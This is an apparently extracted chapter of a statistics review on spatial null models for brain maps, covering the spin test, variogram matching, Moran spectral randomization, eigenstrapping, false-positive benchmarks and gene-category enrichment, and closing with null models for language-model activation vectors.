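To keep a map's smoothness, a null model needs a way to describe it. The variogram describes it separately for each distance. For a map $x$, it is half the average squared difference between values at places a distance $d$ apart:

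$$\gamma(d) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{mean}\left[(x_i - x_j)^2\right] \quad \text{over pairs at distance } d.$$

If each value on the ring has a variance of 1, the variogram at $k$ steps is $1 - 0.9^k$, which is 0.10 between neighbours, 0.41 at five steps and 0.88 at twenty. The curve levels off at the variance of the map, a height geostatisticians call the sill. Measurement noise raises the whole curve, so it starts above zero even for places very close together. This starting height is called the nugget. A map of pure noise has a flat variogram.

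Moran's $I$ condenses the smoothness into one number. The researcher first chooses a weight $w_{ij}$ for each pair of places, usually larger for closer pairs, and then computes

$$I = \frac{N}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}(x_i - \bar{x})(x_j - \bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}.$$

$I$ resembles a correlation between each place and its neighbours. It is near zero for noise, and close to 0.9 on the ring if only adjacent places have weight. Its size depends on the weights, so values are comparable only between maps if they are computed with the same weights. NiSpace computes $I$ from the full matrix of distances between 200 brain regions, and with those weights even very smooth synthetic maps average only 0.14.

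Both measures suit stationary maps, whose average, variance and smoothness are the same everywhere. A map whose values rise steadily from one end of the brain to the other is not stationary, nor is one that is smooth at the front and patchy at the back.

### The spin test

The spin test creates surrogates by moving the whole map. Imaging software represents the cortex of each hemisphere as a mesh of points called vertices, and it can inflate that folded mesh into a sphere. As Vos de Wael, Benkarim and colleagues (2020), in *BrainSpace*, describe it, the test then has three steps:

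1. Draw a rotation at random, with every rotation of the sphere equally likely, and apply it to the coordinates of all vertices.
2. Give each rotated vertex the value of the nearest vertex in the original position.
3. Correlate the resulting map with the second map, which stays where it was.

Repeating this a thousand times gives the null distribution. Each rotation randomizes the pattern's position and keeps nearly everything else about the map, including its values, its smoothness and the shapes of its patches. This represents chance fairly only if the pattern was equally likely to occur in any position on the sphere. Inflation also stretches some areas of the cortex more than others, so distances on the sphere only approximate those on the brain.

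*Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence* (2026) models each map in this test as a group average over participants. As the number of participants grows, individual differences average out, and the null distribution comes to depend only on how the two average patterns line up under rotation. Recruiting more people therefore makes each map more accurate but doesn't shrink the correlations that arise by chance between two smooth patterns.

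The main practical difficulty is the medial wall, an area on the inner face of each hemisphere where the mesh has no cortex and so no data. Most rotations move this area onto the cortex, leaving some places without a value. Many researchers also average their data over regions called parcels, and a rotated parcel rarely lines up exactly with another one. *Spatial null models*, an online companion to a comparison of these methods, describes five ways of handling parcels.

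| Variant | How a parcel gets its new value | Can values repeat? | Medial wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vázquez-Rodríguez | From the parcel whose rotated centre is nearest | Yes | Filled from the nearest parcel |
| Baum | The most common value among its rotated vertices | Yes | Parcels it covers completely drop out |
| Cornblath | The average of its rotated vertices | Very rarely | Parcels it covers completely drop out |
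| Váša | One-to-one matching, most distant pairs first | No | Ignored |
| Hungarian | One-to-one matching with the smallest total distance | No | Ignored |

Every variant has a drawback. Filling gaps from nearby parcels repeats some values and loses others, and averaging slightly changes the distribution of values. One-to-one matching preserves every value exactly, but it has to assign parcels that land in the medial wall elsewhere, which can separate values that were neighbours.

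Results near the significance threshold can also depend on the mesh. Markello, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *neuromaps*, transferred the same two maps between standard meshes. The correlation fell only from 0.223 to 0.217, but the spin test's p-value rose from 0.049 to 0.097.

### Variogram matching

Viladomat and colleagues proposed a different approach that needs no sphere. It destroys the map's layout completely and then puts the smoothness back. Burt and colleagues adapted it for the brain in software called BrainSMASH, which makes each surrogate as follows:

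1. Compute the variogram of the real map. This is the target.
2. Shuffle the map's values freely among places.
3. Smooth the shuffled map by replacing each value with a weighted average over its $k$ nearest neighbours, with weights that decay exponentially with distance.
4. Compute the variogram $\gamma_k$ of the smoothed map and find the numbers $\beta$ and $\alpha$ that bring $\beta\gamma_k + \alpha$ closest to the target.
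5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for several values of $k$ and keep the one with the best fit.
6. Rescale the smoothed map $x_k$ and add noise $z$ with a variance of 1:

$$\hat{x} = \sqrt{|\beta|}\;x_k + \sqrt{|\alpha|}\;z.$$

The square roots in the last step follow from the definition of the variogram. Multiplying a map by $c$ multiplies its variogram by $c^2$, and adding independent noise with variance $\alpha$ raises the variogram by $\alpha$ at every distance.

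The surrogate approximately preserves the variogram and randomizes the rest of the layout. Smoothing also changes the values, but the researcher can restore them by assigning the original values to the surrogate's points in rank order, so that the highest point gets the highest original value. The method assumes that the map is stationary and normally distributed. It also needs a sensible measure of distance. BrainSMASH's *Approach* uses distance along the folded surface for the cortex and straight-line distance for deeper structures.

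By default, BrainSMASH fits only the shortest quarter of all distances, because autocorrelation is assumed to be mostly local. Koussis, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Generation of surrogate brain maps preserving spatial autocorrelation*, found that the resulting surrogates matched the real maps over short distances but were not smooth enough over longer ones. Very broad variation, the kind most likely to line up by chance, was therefore too weak in the surrogates.

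Viladomat and colleagues first used the method to test whether remote tropical forests in the Americas contain more species. Across 19,926 locations, the correlation between remoteness and biodiversity was 0.224. The standard test gave a p-value of effectively zero, and the variogram-matched surrogates gave 0.057.

Burt and colleagues retested two findings about the cortex, each measured in 180 regions. The first was a correlation of −0.43 between distance from the primary visual area and the main axis along which gene activity varies. Its p-value rose from $2.3 \times 10^{-9}$ to 0.25, the value a standard two-sided test would give for the same correlation in about nine independent regions. The second was that the T1w/T2w ratio is higher in sensory networks than in association networks, which handle more abstract processing. This difference remained significant, though its p-value rose from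 less than 0.0001 under free shuffling to 0.01. The first result needs some caution because a map of distance from one point is a steady trend, which fits poorly with the assumption of stationarity.

### Moran spectral randomization

A map can also be written as a sum of fixed spatial patterns, some broad and some fine. A null model can then keep how much of each pattern the map contains and randomize how the patterns combine. For a time series or a regular grid, the Fourier transform supplies suitable patterns, namely waves of different frequencies. Wagner and Dray (2015), in *Generating spatially constrained null models for irregularly spaced data*, extended the approach to places at irregular positions by computing the patterns from the places themselves:

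1. Build a matrix of weights between places, such as the inverse of the distance between them.
2. Centre the matrix, so that its rows and columns average zero, and compute its eigenvectors $m_1, m_2, \dots$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ Each eigenvector is a spatial pattern, and broad patterns have the largest eigenvalues.
3. Write the map as its average plus a sum of patterns, $x = \bar{x} + \sum_k a_k m_k$.
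4. Randomize the coefficients $a_k$ and add the patterns up again.

With these patterns, Moran's $I$ becomes a weighted average of the eigenvalues:

$$I \propto \frac{\sum_k a_k^2 \lambda_k}{\sum_k a_k^2}.$$

The variance and Moran's $I$ depend only on the squares of the coefficients. The simplest procedure, called singleton, flips the sign of each coefficient at random. This preserves both statistics exactly but changes where the map's high and low values fall.

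The pair procedure takes coefficients two at a time and redistributes their combined power. Coefficients of 3 and 4, for example, become $5\cos\phi$ and $5\sin\phi$ for a random angle $\phi$. This allows far more surrogates, but Moran's $I$ changes slightly unless the two eigenvalues are equal. *null_moran*, from the Oslo research centre LCBC, reduces this error by pairing patterns with nearly equal eigenvalues. A triplet procedure that Dray describes in *Moran spectral randomization* keeps Moran's $I$ exactly by working with three coefficients at a time.

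There are $2^{n}$ ways to flip the signs of $n$ coefficients, but a very smooth map may consist almost entirely of two or three broad patterns, and flipping three signs gives only eight clearly different maps. NiSpace attributes the method's problems with very smooth data to this shortage of distinct maps. Koussis and colleagues add that many of these surrogates are strongly correlated with the original map or close to its mirror image, so the null distribution can have several separate peaks.

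The method assumes stationarity, and Wagner and Dray found it sensitive to linear trends. One advantage is that when each place has several measurements, as with vector data, applying the same sign flips to every measurement preserves the correlations between them.

### Eigenstrapping

Koussis and colleagues use patterns derived from the shape of the cortex. Their geometric eigenmodes are the solutions $\psi$ of

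$$\Delta \psi = -\lambda \psi,$$

where $\Delta$ is the Laplace–Beltrami operator, which measures how the value at a point differs from the average around it on a curved surface. The same equation describes the patterns in which a drum can vibrate. Modes with a small $\lambda$ have long wavelengths, and modes with a large $\lambda$ have short ones.

On a perfect sphere, these modes come in groups of three, five, seven and so on, and all modes in a group have the same wavelength. Any mixture of modes from one group has that wavelength too, so a null model can mix them freely without changing the map's smoothness. The cortex is not a sphere, and its modes have only similar wavelengths within each group. Eigenstrapping corrects for the difference:

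1. Compute the modes, and find how much of each one the map contains. These amounts are the coefficients.
2. Sort the modes into groups of three, five, seven and so on, from long wavelengths to short.
3. Divide each mode by $\sqrt{\lambda}$ to put the modes of a group on an equal footing.
4. Apply a random rotation within each group, drawn separately for every group, and multiply by $\sqrt{\lambda}$ again.
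5. Add up the rotated modes with the original coefficients.

A group of seven modes is rotated in an abstract seven-dimensional space, not on the surface of the brain. Rotating the modes has the same effect as rotating their coefficients, apart from the correction for unequal wavelengths. If a group of three has coefficients 3, 0 and 4, a rotation might turn them into 0, 5 and 0. The sum of squares is 25 in both cases, so the group contributes the same variance, but its peaks are in different places.

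The surrogate therefore keeps the amount of variation at each wavelength the researcher includes. It randomizes the position of the pattern at each wavelength and how these patterns line up with one another. Adding many independently rotated patterns pushes the values towards a normal distribution, so an optional last step restores the original values.

The user chooses only the number of modes. A complete description of a mesh with 32,492 vertices would take nearly as many modes, but Koussis and colleagues used 6,000 in their first tests and consider 200 to 500 enough for typical smoothed brain scans. Unlike the effective sample size for Gaussian fields, the method doesn't use a formula for how similarity declines with distance. But it treats smoothness as a property of the whole map, so it cannot reproduce large differences in smoothness between parts of the cortex.

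### Shifting a series or randomizing its phases

Koussis and colleagues liken the spin test to cyclically shifting a time series, and eigenstrapping to Fourier phase randomization. A time series is a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its height) and a phase (where its peaks fall). The amplitudes alone determine the autocorrelation. A cyclic shift moves the whole series along and wraps the end around to the beginning, so the length of the shift determines how much each phase changes. Phase randomization draws a new phase for each wave separately.

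On a complete sphere, the spin test and eigenstrapping both mix modes within their groups. In the spin test, the same three angles determine the mixing in every group. Eigenstrapping draws a separate rotation for each group, and the rotation for the group of seven modes alone has 21 angles. Sign flipping in Moran spectral randomization lies between the two because it treats each pattern independently but can only keep or reverse its sign.

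Both kinds of surrogate preserve autocorrelation, but shifting a time series also preserves its shapes, so a sharp spike appears in every shifted copy. Randomizing the phases removes the spike because the waves that formed it no longer peak together. Koussis and colleagues showed the same difference on the cortex by projecting a picture of a face onto it. The spin test moved and distorted the face but left its fine texture largely intact. The eigenstrapped surrogates had the same variogram but no recognizable face.

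The spin test is therefore unsuitable for testing a claim about texture, such as that a map contains stripes. Every surrogate would have the stripes too, just as a circle of months stays a circle when the month names are shuffled. Eigenstrapping would remove the stripes while keeping the smoothness. Either null can work in principle for a correlation between two maps, because a correlation doesn't depend on texture in the same way. Koussis and colleagues still warn that, because the spin test varies only three angles, a rotated map may end up nearly aligned with the original.

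### Coverage, cost and choice of method

The methods also differ in how they handle the medial wall. Variogram matching and Moran spectral randomization can leave it out because they need only distances or weights between locations with data. Eigenstrapping treats the wall as an edge and requires the modes to have zero slope as they reach it.

| Method | Medial wall | Below the cortex | Time for 1,000 cortical surrogates |
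|---|---|---|---|
| Spin test | Rotates into the data | Only with a sphere made for each structure | About 100 seconds |
| Variogram matching | Left out | Yes | About 10,000 seconds |
| Moran spectral randomization | Left out | Yes | One matrix decomposition, then quick sign flips |
| Eigenstrapping | Treated as an edge | Yes, with a mesh of each structure | About 1,000 seconds |

The times are order-of-magnitude figures that Koussis and colleagues measured on one processor thread. A faster option brings eigenstrapping below 100 seconds. For the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, eigenstrapping took about 10 seconds and BrainSMASH about 1,000.

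Memory can be a bigger obstacle than time. A scan in neuromaps' *Spatial nulls for significance testing* has 224,705 voxels (the small cubes that make up a three-dimensional image). The full matrix of distances between them has about 50 billion entries and takes up 200 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The documentation advises restricting the analysis to grey matter first. For detailed maps of the cortex, Burt and colleagues stored distances only to each vertex's 1,000 nearest neighbours and fitted the variogram on 1,000 randomly chosen vertices, which cut memory use by a factor of about 900.

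Methods for regions below the cortex vary widely. *Morphological and anatomical variations in subcortical anatomy between humans and chimpanzees* (2026) adapted the spin test to three deep structures by making a separate sphere for each. *Cognition emerges from phase dynamics of intrinsic coordination* (2026) used the spin test for the cortex and Moran spectral randomization elsewhere. *The role of network connectivity and transcriptomic vulnerability* (2026), a study of multiple sclerosis, also used the spin test for the cortex but shuffled the labels of deeper regions freely. A free shuffle does not preserve any smoothness among those regions, so its p-values are not comparable with the cortical ones.

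Software packages recommend different methods too. Neuromaps uses the spin test by default for surface data and variogram matching for volumes, while NiSpace uses Moran spectral randomization for both. Vos de Wael and colleagues recommend the spin test where the data fit on a sphere and Moran spectral randomization otherwise.

The choice of method can decide whether a correlation counts as significant. Koussis and colleagues correlated the main axis of gene activity in the cortex with four other maps and tested each correlation with three of the methods. Three correlations were significant with every method. The fourth, with a map summarizing which cognitive functions activate which areas, had a p-value of 0.008 with BrainSMASH, 0.062 with the spin test and 0.39 with eigenstrapping. BrainSMASH had the narrowest null distribution for all four maps, as expected if its surrogates lack broad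 regions of high and low values, and it also gave the most false positives in their simulations. *Aging and metabolism contribute separately to brain–body health* (2026) used both the spin test and BrainSMASH on its maps, which at least shows whether a conclusion depends on the choice between them.

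## How often do the brain-mapping nulls still give false positives?

Researchers can't tell from real maps which of two disagreeing null models is right, because nobody knows whether the maps are truly related. BrainSMASH and eigenstrapping, for example, disagreed about maps of gene activity and cognitive functions. Researchers therefore measure how often a method errs by running it on simulated maps whose relationship they know.

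### Testing a test

Most benchmarks use Gaussian random fields, which are sums of random waves. The power of the waves at spatial frequency $k$ is proportional to $|k|^{-\alpha}$, so $\alpha = 0$ gives pure noise and larger values of $\alpha$ give smoother maps. The researcher draws many pairs of independent maps, runs the complete test on each pair and counts the p-values below 0.05. Because the maps are independent, each of these is a false positive, and a valid test should produce one for about 5% of the pairs. A higher rate usually means that the surrogates' correlations vary too little. A rate well below 5% is also a fault, because the test will then miss real relationships.

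The count has a sampling error of its own. With $n$ pairs, a valid test gives a rate in the range

$$0.05 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{n}}$$

about 95% of the time. That is 3.1% to 6.9% for the 500 pairs that NiSpace uses per condition, and 3.6% to 6.4% for 1,000 pairs.

In 2021, Markello and Misic published the benchmark that later ones follow. As their online guide, *Simulated data analyses*, describes, they generated three-dimensional random fields, treated them as brain scans and read off the values on the cortex. They simulated 1,000 pairs of maps at each level of smoothness, from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 3$, and used 10,000 surrogates per test. They ran naive tests, which ignore spatial structure, alongside five versions of the spin test, Moran spectral randomization, variogram matching and an older method from Burt's group. They could also fix the correlation within a pair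 at 0.15, by starting from correlated random numbers and discarding any pair that lost the correlation when smoothed. With the correlation fixed, any change in p-values with smoothness must come from how the null model responds to smoothness.

In Markello and Misic's benchmark, the naive tests gave too many false positives on smooth maps. The spatial nulls gave far fewer, but their false positive rates still exceeded 5%, and the number of cortical parcels made little difference. Koussis and colleagues summarize the benchmark's false positive rates for the spin test and variogram matching on very smooth maps as 2 to 10 times too high, which would be 10% to 50% at a 5% threshold.

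*Recommendations for spatial nulls*, from the same guide, favours the Cornblath version of the spin test for data in parcels, though two other versions had very similar error rates. It also suggests running several nulls and trusting the results they agree on, but gives no rule for how many must agree. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks if the methods tend to fail on the same maps, and most of them perform poorly on very smooth maps.

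### Error rates by smoothness

Two later benchmarks report false-positive rates for individual methods. Koussis and colleagues tested their own method, eigenstrapping, against the spin test and BrainSMASH on 1,000 pairs per level. In July 2026, NiSpace's developers tested Moran spectral randomization on 200 cortical regions, varying the number of spatial patterns it used.

| Null model | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 3$ |
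|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenstrapping (Koussis and colleagues) | 5.3% | 3.5% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| Spin test (Koussis and colleagues) | 5.7% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 12.3% |
| Moran, 15 patterns (NiSpace) | 7.8% | 1.6% | 5.0% | 10.4% |
| Moran, 100 patterns (NiSpace) | 6.8% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 15.2% |

NiSpace reports a false positive rate of 60% to 70% for free shuffling on smooth maps. The spatial nulls all do much better, but most still give too many false positives at $\alpha = 3$.

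How much this matters depends on how smooth real maps are. NiSpace's developers compared Moran's $I$ for simulated and real maps and placed most brain data between $\alpha = 0$ and $\alpha = 2$. NiSpace's 49 PET maps, for example, have an average $I$ of 0.08, against 0.10 for simulated maps with $\alpha = 2$. But one collection of 11,146 gene-activity maps averages 0.13, close to the 0.14 of simulated maps with $\alpha = 3$. The last column of the table is the relevant one for maps like these.

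The number of patterns matters as much as the choice of method. NiSpace's default of 15 patterns gives a valid test at $\alpha = 2$, but is too strict at $\alpha = 1$ and too lenient at $\alpha = 3$. Raising the number to 100 more than doubles the error rate at $\alpha = 2$. NiSpace attributes the slightly high rates for pure noise to surrogates that are smoother than the data, but smoothness in only one of two maps shouldn't change how widely their correlations vary. All the variants used the same 500 pairs, so an unlucky draw may have raised all the rates together.

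Eigenstrapping has a similar setting, the number of modes, which Koussis and colleagues adjusted to the smoothness of the simulated maps. They used 2,000 to 2,500 modes for the roughest maps and three to eight for the smoothest. With three modes, every surrogate is a mixture of the same three broad patterns. The rates in the table therefore apply to eigenstrapping with a well-chosen number of modes, and a researcher with one real map has to estimate its smoothness to choose that number. NiSpace's benchmark leaves out eigenstrapping, so it can't confirm the developers' figures. Koussis and colleagues also found that the error rates of all three methods rise for maps smoother than $\alpha = 3$.

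A valid test may still have little chance of finding a real relationship. When Koussis and colleagues simulated maps with true correlations from 0.1 to 0.9, eigenstrapping detected nearly all of them in rough maps but missed many in the smoothest ones. No null model can avoid this problem entirely: with ten effective observations, a correlation must be about 0.63 to reach the 5% level in the standard test.

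BrainSMASH had by far the highest false positive rates in their benchmark, 29.2% at $\alpha = 2$ and 36.3% at $\alpha = 3$. This fits their finding that its surrogates lack broad regions of high and low values. But *Clarifying and extending permutation tests on brain map correspondence through mixed-effects modeling* found that BrainSMASH and the spin test had very similar error rates and power. Its simulations used stationary maps with a smoothness parameter of 0.5, at the rough end of the range, and maps that rough have little broad variation for the surrogates to miss. The two results are therefore compatible, and BrainSMASH's reliability seems to depend heavily on the smoothness of the map and how well the user fits the variogram.

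### Why the spin test fails on the cortex

Bazinet, Liu and Misic (2025), in *The effect of spherical projection on spin tests for brain maps*, traced the spin test's errors to the projections before and after the rotation. The rotation itself preserves distances on the sphere, but a folded cortex and a sphere have different curvature, so no projection between them can preserve every distance. A patch of cortex may be stretched on its way to the sphere, and after the rotation it may land where the return projection stretches it again. The surrogate then has a different smoothness from the original map.

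To isolate this effect, they simulated 1,000 maps at each of six levels of smoothness, once directly on the sphere and once on the cortex. They correlated every map with the other 999 and tested each correlation with 1,000 rotations, which gave a separate false positive rate for every map. The average rate was 5% at every level of smoothness for maps made on the sphere, but it rose with smoothness for maps made on the cortex. The rotations were the same in both cases, so the projection must be responsible for the increase.

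Rotated versions of the spherical maps differed from the originals in Moran's $I$, a measure of spatial autocorrelation, by an average of only 0.0007, compared with 0.03 for the cortical maps. Maps that lost more autocorrelation through rotation tended to have higher false positive rates (correlation 0.76). This is expected because rougher surrogates have a narrower null distribution.

The simulated cortical maps were smooth in terms of straight-line distance, so two points facing each other across a fold had similar values even though they may lie far apart on the sphere. Maps that are smooth in terms of distance along the surface might give fewer false positives.

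The spin test can be too lenient or too strict for a real brain map. Bazinet and colleagues compared Moran's $I$ for 28 published maps with Moran's $I$ for rotated versions of the same maps. A map of how much brain connectivity varies between people was 2.17 standard deviations smoother than its rotated versions, so a spin test of it is probably too lenient. A map of cerebral blood volume was 1.63 standard deviations rougher than its rotated versions, which would tend to make the test too strict. The spin test's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to its error rate for a particular map.

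Some rotations distort distances much more than others, so Bazinet and colleagues tried removing the worst ones. They scored each of 10,000 rotations by correlating the distances between vertices before and after the whole procedure. The false positive rate fell as they discarded more low-scoring rotations, and it reached 5% when they had discarded 77.5%, leaving 2,250. The cutoff at that point was a correlation of 0.64.

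Discarding surrogates also makes false negatives more likely. The remaining surrogates resemble the original map more closely, so their correlations with the second map tend to be closer to the original's, and a real relationship is harder to detect. The same resemblance lowers the false positive rate, so the remaining surrogates may still be too rough even if the rate is exactly 5%. Discarding more than 77.5% brought the rate below 5%, and Bazinet and colleagues caution that the best cutoff may differ for other data.

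### Gene categories and random brain maps

Many studies take one brain map and search for groups of genes whose activity follows the same pattern. Researchers correlate the map with the activity map of every gene, then average the correlations within each category (such as genes involved in learning) of a standard catalogue. To test whether an average is unusually high, they conventionally use a null model that fills the category with randomly chosen genes.

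Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021), in *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, tested this procedure on 10,000 brain maps of independent random numbers. They first scrambled each gene's activity separately to find the error rate expected when the genes have no structure. After correction for the number of categories, the average category was significant for 0.002% of the random maps. With real gene activity, the average rose to 1.5% for the mouse brain and 1.0% for the human cortex, increases of 875-fold and 582-fold.

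The multiples are so large because the starting rate is low. The false-positive rate averages 1%, but the errors are concentrated in certain categories. The category of genes that regulate synaptic plasticity (changes in the strength of connections between neurons) was significant for 23% of the random maps in the mouse.

These first brain maps had no spatial autocorrelation, so smoothness cannot explain the inflation. The cause is coexpression, meaning that genes in a category often have similar activity maps. Suppose the activity maps of two genes have a correlation of 0.3. Across many random brain maps, the two genes' correlations with the brain map will then also have a correlation of 0.3, because whatever resemblance the brain map has to one gene it partly shares with the other. If a single gene's correlation with a random map has variance $v$, the average over $m$ genes has variance

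$$\frac{v}{m}\,[1 + (m-1)c],$$

where $c$ is the average correlation between pairs of genes in the category. The bracketed term is the same design effect that arises for sentences from shared templates.

For 40 genes with $c = 0.3$, close to the highest values that Fulcher and colleagues found in the human cortex, the bracketed term is 12.7. The standard deviation of the category's average is therefore 3.6 times what it would be for 40 unrelated genes. If the randomly chosen genes in the null are unrelated, a test at the 5% level, without correction for multiple tests, would give a false positive for about 58% of random brain maps.

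Spatial smoothness adds a second source of error. When Fulcher and colleagues gave the random brain maps realistic autocorrelation, the average error rate rose to 2.8% in the mouse and 2.2% in the human, even though the rate fell for most categories. It tended to rise for categories whose genes also had smooth activity maps, especially when those maps varied over distances similar to those in the brain maps.

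Their replacement null randomizes the brain map instead of the genes. Each surrogate map goes through the same analysis with the real gene categories, which preserves the genes' coexpression and smoothness. The surrogate maps can be independent random numbers or spatially autocorrelated. Nine of 14 analyses of real data had significant categories under the conventional null. Only one still did with random-number maps, and none did with autocorrelated maps. For the link between aerobic respiration genes and the density of oligodendrocytes (cells that insulate nerve fibres), the uncorrected p-value was $5 \times 10^{-7}$ under the conventional null, 0.01 with random-number maps and 0.06 with autocorrelated maps.

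Some of the findings that lost significance may still be true, because the mouse cortex analyses covered only 38 regions and had to correct for many categories. The new null is also sometimes less strict than the conventional one. For the density of inhibitory neurons in the mouse cortex, 149 categories were significant under the new null with random-number maps, compared with eight under the conventional null. That density follows a dominant pattern of gene activity, so randomly chosen genes correlate with it too. The 149 categories were more strongly related to the density map than to random maps, but most were no more strongly related to it than other genes were.

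Fulcher and colleagues also surveyed 76 published analyses and found that gene categories with high error rates on random maps were reported more often. Some of those results may be real, because genes with roles in the brain are both coexpressed and plausible candidates. But that plausibility also makes false positives hard to notice. A link between brain connectivity and synaptic genes looks sensible. Few readers would accept a link between connectivity and keratinization, a process that hardens skin and nails, yet that link was also highly significant under the conventional null.

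### How the test statistic can undo a good null

A test that randomizes the brain map can still be unreliable if the researcher summarizes the gene correlations badly. Cao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling the molecular relevance of brain phenotypes*, compared eight summary statistics, including the mean, the mean absolute value and the number of individually significant genes. They paired each statistic with two nulls, one that resampled genes and one that rotated the brain map, and applied all 16 tests to 1,000 random brain maps and 500 random sets of genes.

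With rotated maps, nearly every gene set matched about 5% of the random brain maps, as it should. But when Cao and colleagues counted the errors for each brain map, they found them concentrated in a small share of the maps. With the mean absolute correlation, 72 of the 1,000 maps matched more than 80% of the 500 gene sets, and 13 matched all of them. For three other statistics that ignore the sign of the correlations, 55 to 74 maps matched more than 80%. A researcher who tests many gene sets against one meaningless map would usually find few matches, but about one time in 14 would find more than 80% of them significant.

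These maps tended to correlate positively with many genes and negatively with many others, with few correlations near zero. If half of all genes had a correlation of 0.4 with a map and the other half had −0.4, any set of genes would have a mean absolute correlation of 0.4, however the researcher chose it. Most rotated maps lack this two-peaked distribution, so 0.4 looks extreme by comparison. The ordinary mean is much less vulnerable because the positive and negative correlations largely cancel in a random set.

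Resampling genes avoids this problem because every surrogate keeps the same brain map and therefore the same two-peaked distribution. But it breaks up the coexpression within a gene set, which inflates the false-positive rate when the statistic is the ordinary mean. The choice of statistic therefore has opposite effects under the two nulls.

| Null model | Mean correlation | Mean absolute correlation |
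|---|---|---|
| Resampled genes | Too many false positives for coexpressed gene sets | No clear inflation |
| Rotated brain maps | No clear inflation for any gene set, and less for two-peaked maps | Some maps match nearly every gene set |

Cao and colleagues recommend the ordinary mean with rotated maps, and the mean absolute correlation or a similar statistic with resampled genes. Another option is to resample only gene sets with matching coexpression, which reduced the inflation in their tests. Rotating the map and resampling the genes at the same time did not help, because the combined null had the weaknesses of both. Researchers can instead run the two nulls separately and keep only the gene sets that pass both, but they will miss some real relationships.

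The random brain maps in this comparison had only 34 regions and weak autocorrelation, so the results don't show how the tests behave on very smooth maps. But the two-peaked pattern does occur in real data, and it was pronounced in maps of the cortical thickness differences associated with ADHD and autism. For those maps, the statistics that ignore sign gave more significant gene sets when tested against rotated maps than against resampled genes.

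## How can structure-preserving nulls be built for sets of vectors?

Brain-mapping nulls require a location for each value. A spin test rotates a map over the cortical surface, and variogram matching uses the distances between locations. Activation vectors have no cortical locations, so a researcher who wants a comparable null must first decide what to use in place of spatial location.

### Dependence between coordinates and between items

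The activation vectors of $n$ items, such as sentences, form an $n \times d$ table $X$ with one row per item and one column per coordinate. Coordinates can depend on one another, which the covariance matrix records. Items can also depend on one another, for example when they are sentences from the same template, neighbouring tokens in a text, or words of similar frequency. Dependence between items is the closest counterpart of spatial autocorrelation, with an item's template, topic, time or frequency taking the place of its location.

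Dependence between coordinates and dependence between vectors need separate treatment because many nulls preserve only one. For example, Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real data preserve the dependence between coordinates, but each vector is drawn independently. If 1,000 real sentences come from 20 templates, their vectors may form 20 clusters that the surrogates lack, and a test may reject the null because of those clusters.

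### Nulls that treat items as independent

The isotropic null is a set of vectors whose $n \times d$ entries are all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. It preserves only the number of items and the number of dimensions. Quigley considers an excess over this null to be weak evidence, because any departure from unstructured noise can produce one.

The marginal-permuted null starts from the real table:

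1. Shuffle the values in the first column among the items.
2. Do the same for every other column, with a fresh shuffle each time.

Shuffling each coordinate separately across the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) might give (1, 3), (2, 1) and (3, 2). Each coordinate still takes the values 1, 2 and 3, but the points no longer lie on a line. This null keeps each coordinate's mean, variance and extreme values, including massive activations. It destroys the correlations between coordinates and the dependence between items.

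The effect of shuffling depends on the axes. If the researcher first rotates the cloud so that its principal axes become the columns, the columns are uncorrelated. Shuffling each column separately then preserves the variance along each axis exactly and the covariance matrix on average. This variant is useful when the data's values along the principal axes are far from Gaussian.

The covariance-matched null replaces the vectors with Gaussian ones:

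1. Compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $S$ of the real vectors.
2. Find a lower-triangular matrix $L$ with $L L^\top = S$, a step called Cholesky factorization.
3. For each surrogate vector, draw $d$ independent standard normal numbers $\varepsilon$ and compute

$$z = \mu + L\varepsilon.$$

The covariance of $L\varepsilon$ is $L\,E[\varepsilon\varepsilon^\top]\,L^\top = LL^\top = S$, as intended. For example, if two dimensions have variances 4 and 2 and covariance 2, the surrogate deviations from the mean are $2\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$, which covary because they share $\varepsilon_1$.

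Many other distributions have the same mean and covariance. Points spread evenly around a flat circle, for instance, have the same covariance as a round Gaussian blob of suitable size. The usual reason for choosing the Gaussian is that it has the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is. To see why, let $g$ be the Gaussian density and $p$ any other density with the same mean and covariance. Then

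$$H(p) \le -\int p \log g = -\int g \log g = H(g).$$

The inequality holds for any two densities. The first equality holds because $\log g$ is a quadratic function of the coordinates, and every quadratic function has the same average under $p$ and $g$. The Gaussian therefore adds as little structure as possible beyond the mean and covariance. It destroys clusters, circles and any other pattern that the covariance doesn't determine, along with the dependence between items.

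Estimating the covariance takes many items. With $n \le d$, the sample covariance has no variance at all in some directions, and the surrogates look more concentrated than they should. Quigley's remedy for small sets is Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which mixes the covariance with an isotropic one:

$$S_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-\alpha)S + \alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{d}\,I.$$

With eigenvalues of 4, 1 and 1 and $\alpha = 0.25$, the shrunk eigenvalues are 3.5, 1.25 and 1.25, and the participation ratio rises from 2 to 2.3. Shrinkage makes the surrogates rounder than the data, which introduces its own bias. Quigley applies it when there are fewer than $2d$ items. For a language model with 4,096 coordinates, that threshold is 8,192 items, more than many studies of concepts have.

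If the analysis uses cosines, Quigley scales the real vectors to length 1 before computing the covariance and scales the surrogates to length 1 after drawing them. The second scaling changes the covariance slightly, so he compares the participation ratios of the data and the surrogates as a check.

Comparing the data with both the marginal-permuted and the covariance-matched null helps locate the source of a pattern. If a statistic exceeds only the covariance-matched null, the distributions of the individual coordinates can account for it. If it exceeds only the marginal-permuted null, the covariance can account for it. If it exceeds both, neither property alone can account for it, though the two together might.

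### Fitted and constrained surrogates

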